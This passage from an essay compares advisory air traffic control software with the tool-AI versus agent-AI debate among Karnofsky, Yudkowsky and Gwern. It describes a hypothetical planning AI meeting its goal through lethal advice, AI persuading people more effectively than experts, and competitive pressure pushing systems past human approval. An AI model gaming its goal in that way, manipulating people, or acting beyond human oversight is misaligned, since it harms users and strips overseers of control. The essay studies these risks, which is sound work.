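AutoTraMICS, the German Aerospace Center's system for aircraft on the ground, is tested in a similarly safe setting. People play the pilots in its trials and make scripted mistakes, so the software has to handle delays and wrong turns. But the simulated airport has no baggage carts or fuel trucks, and the software always has accurate times for when aircraft will land and leave their stands. Nöhren and colleagues say that current data link is too slow for the system's tightly timed taxi routes. A version for real airports would need better data and a faster way to send commands.

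| Project | What the software would do itself | Furthest stage publicly reported |
|---|---|---|
| AERA 3 | Issue clearances to aircraft in cruising flight | Development and prototypes; never in service |
| Advanced Airspace Concept | Send solutions to conflicts | Simulation |
| ARGOS | Propose solutions, and later send some instructions | In development; slides by EUROCONTROL (2023) list a silent run beside the centre's system, for avoiding contrails |
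| Project Bluebird | Direct aircraft | Simulation |
| AutoTraMICS | Send taxi commands | Simulation |

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Researchers have had the same argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle almost any intellectual task. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that feared a highly intelligent AI would pursue its goals in ways that harm people. He thought the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car.

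Karnofsky divided a program's work into two steps. First, the program calculates which action would best achieve a goal. Then a tool explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the steps, they can choose to have the program explain its result instead of acting on it.

Air traffic control shows that this separation can work. The partial AERA would have left the second step to controllers, as AutoTraMICS does in its manual mode. But AutoTraMICS can also be switched out of manual mode, and once the first step exists, a provider under pressure has much less left to do before the software acts.

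### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that most of the danger lies in the first step. He argued that a program able to plan better than people would need the same safety work whether or not it carried out its plans. Its designers would have to specify what counts as a good plan and a good explanation, and a small mistake could produce terrible advice.

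He borrows an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient believes it and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, so the advice worked by the program's standard.

Asking the program to explain its advice is not an easy fix. If a chess program recommends a move, its full reason may be a tree of billions of possible games, too many for a person to check. Requiring plans that people can understand gives the program another target, which it may meet in a way its designers did not intend.

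This problem is small for a conflict probe, because designers can define five miles of separation exactly and a controller can often check a suggested turn on the screen. Military plans are closer to Yudkowsky's case. A goal like "win the dispute" leaves much more room for a bad interpretation, and a goal of that kind led to nuclear use in the War on the Rocks game. But his argument is about software that plans better than its users and predicts their reactions, which a combat simulation doesn't do.

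Language models add to that concern because they also write the explanation. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The result shows that an AI with no means of acting can get people to act, although asking for a donation is very different from briefing a general, who has staff to challenge the advice. A headquarters could reduce the risk by having one system calculate the options and a person write the case for each.

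Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally makes suggestions. Computers rearrange their memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval. People mostly notice the programs that give them a choice. He is right, and air traffic control systems likewise exchange flight data between centres automatically.

### Will systems that act win?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition pushes advisory systems towards acting, because people want results more than advice and a person who approves every step eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. If human checks take up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of its decisions, and a rival without the checks will win.

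Gwern also argues that acting makes software more capable. A system that can choose what data to collect, run experiments and see the results will learn more than one that only answers questions. A program could get some of this benefit safely by acting only inside a war game, but it would also learn the simulation's mistakes.

The competitive argument fits war better than air traffic control. An army that decides too slowly may lose to a faster one. An airline that dislikes delays over Maastricht can't hire a rival control centre for the same airspace. AERA also shows that an agency may have little financial reason to buy a system whose benefits go mostly to airlines. Gwern also doubts whether human pilots make flying safer overall, because human error causes most airline accidents. That evidence is weak because accident records leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

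Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of systems that act, but says "the pressure will always be there". Air traffic control supports both points. In 1981 the FAA's experts thought existing technology could automate routine clearances, but people were still issuing them in 2022. Regulation was part of the reason, though cost and engineering problems stopped AERA before anyone had to decide whether it was safe enough to use.

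The tools in control rooms are narrow, and the people who use them are licensed, trained and under a single authority. General-purpose AI has competing developers and millions of untrained users, and companies already sell versions that can run code and operate other software. Decades of keeping air traffic control software advisory are therefore weak evidence that general-purpose AI will stay advisory.
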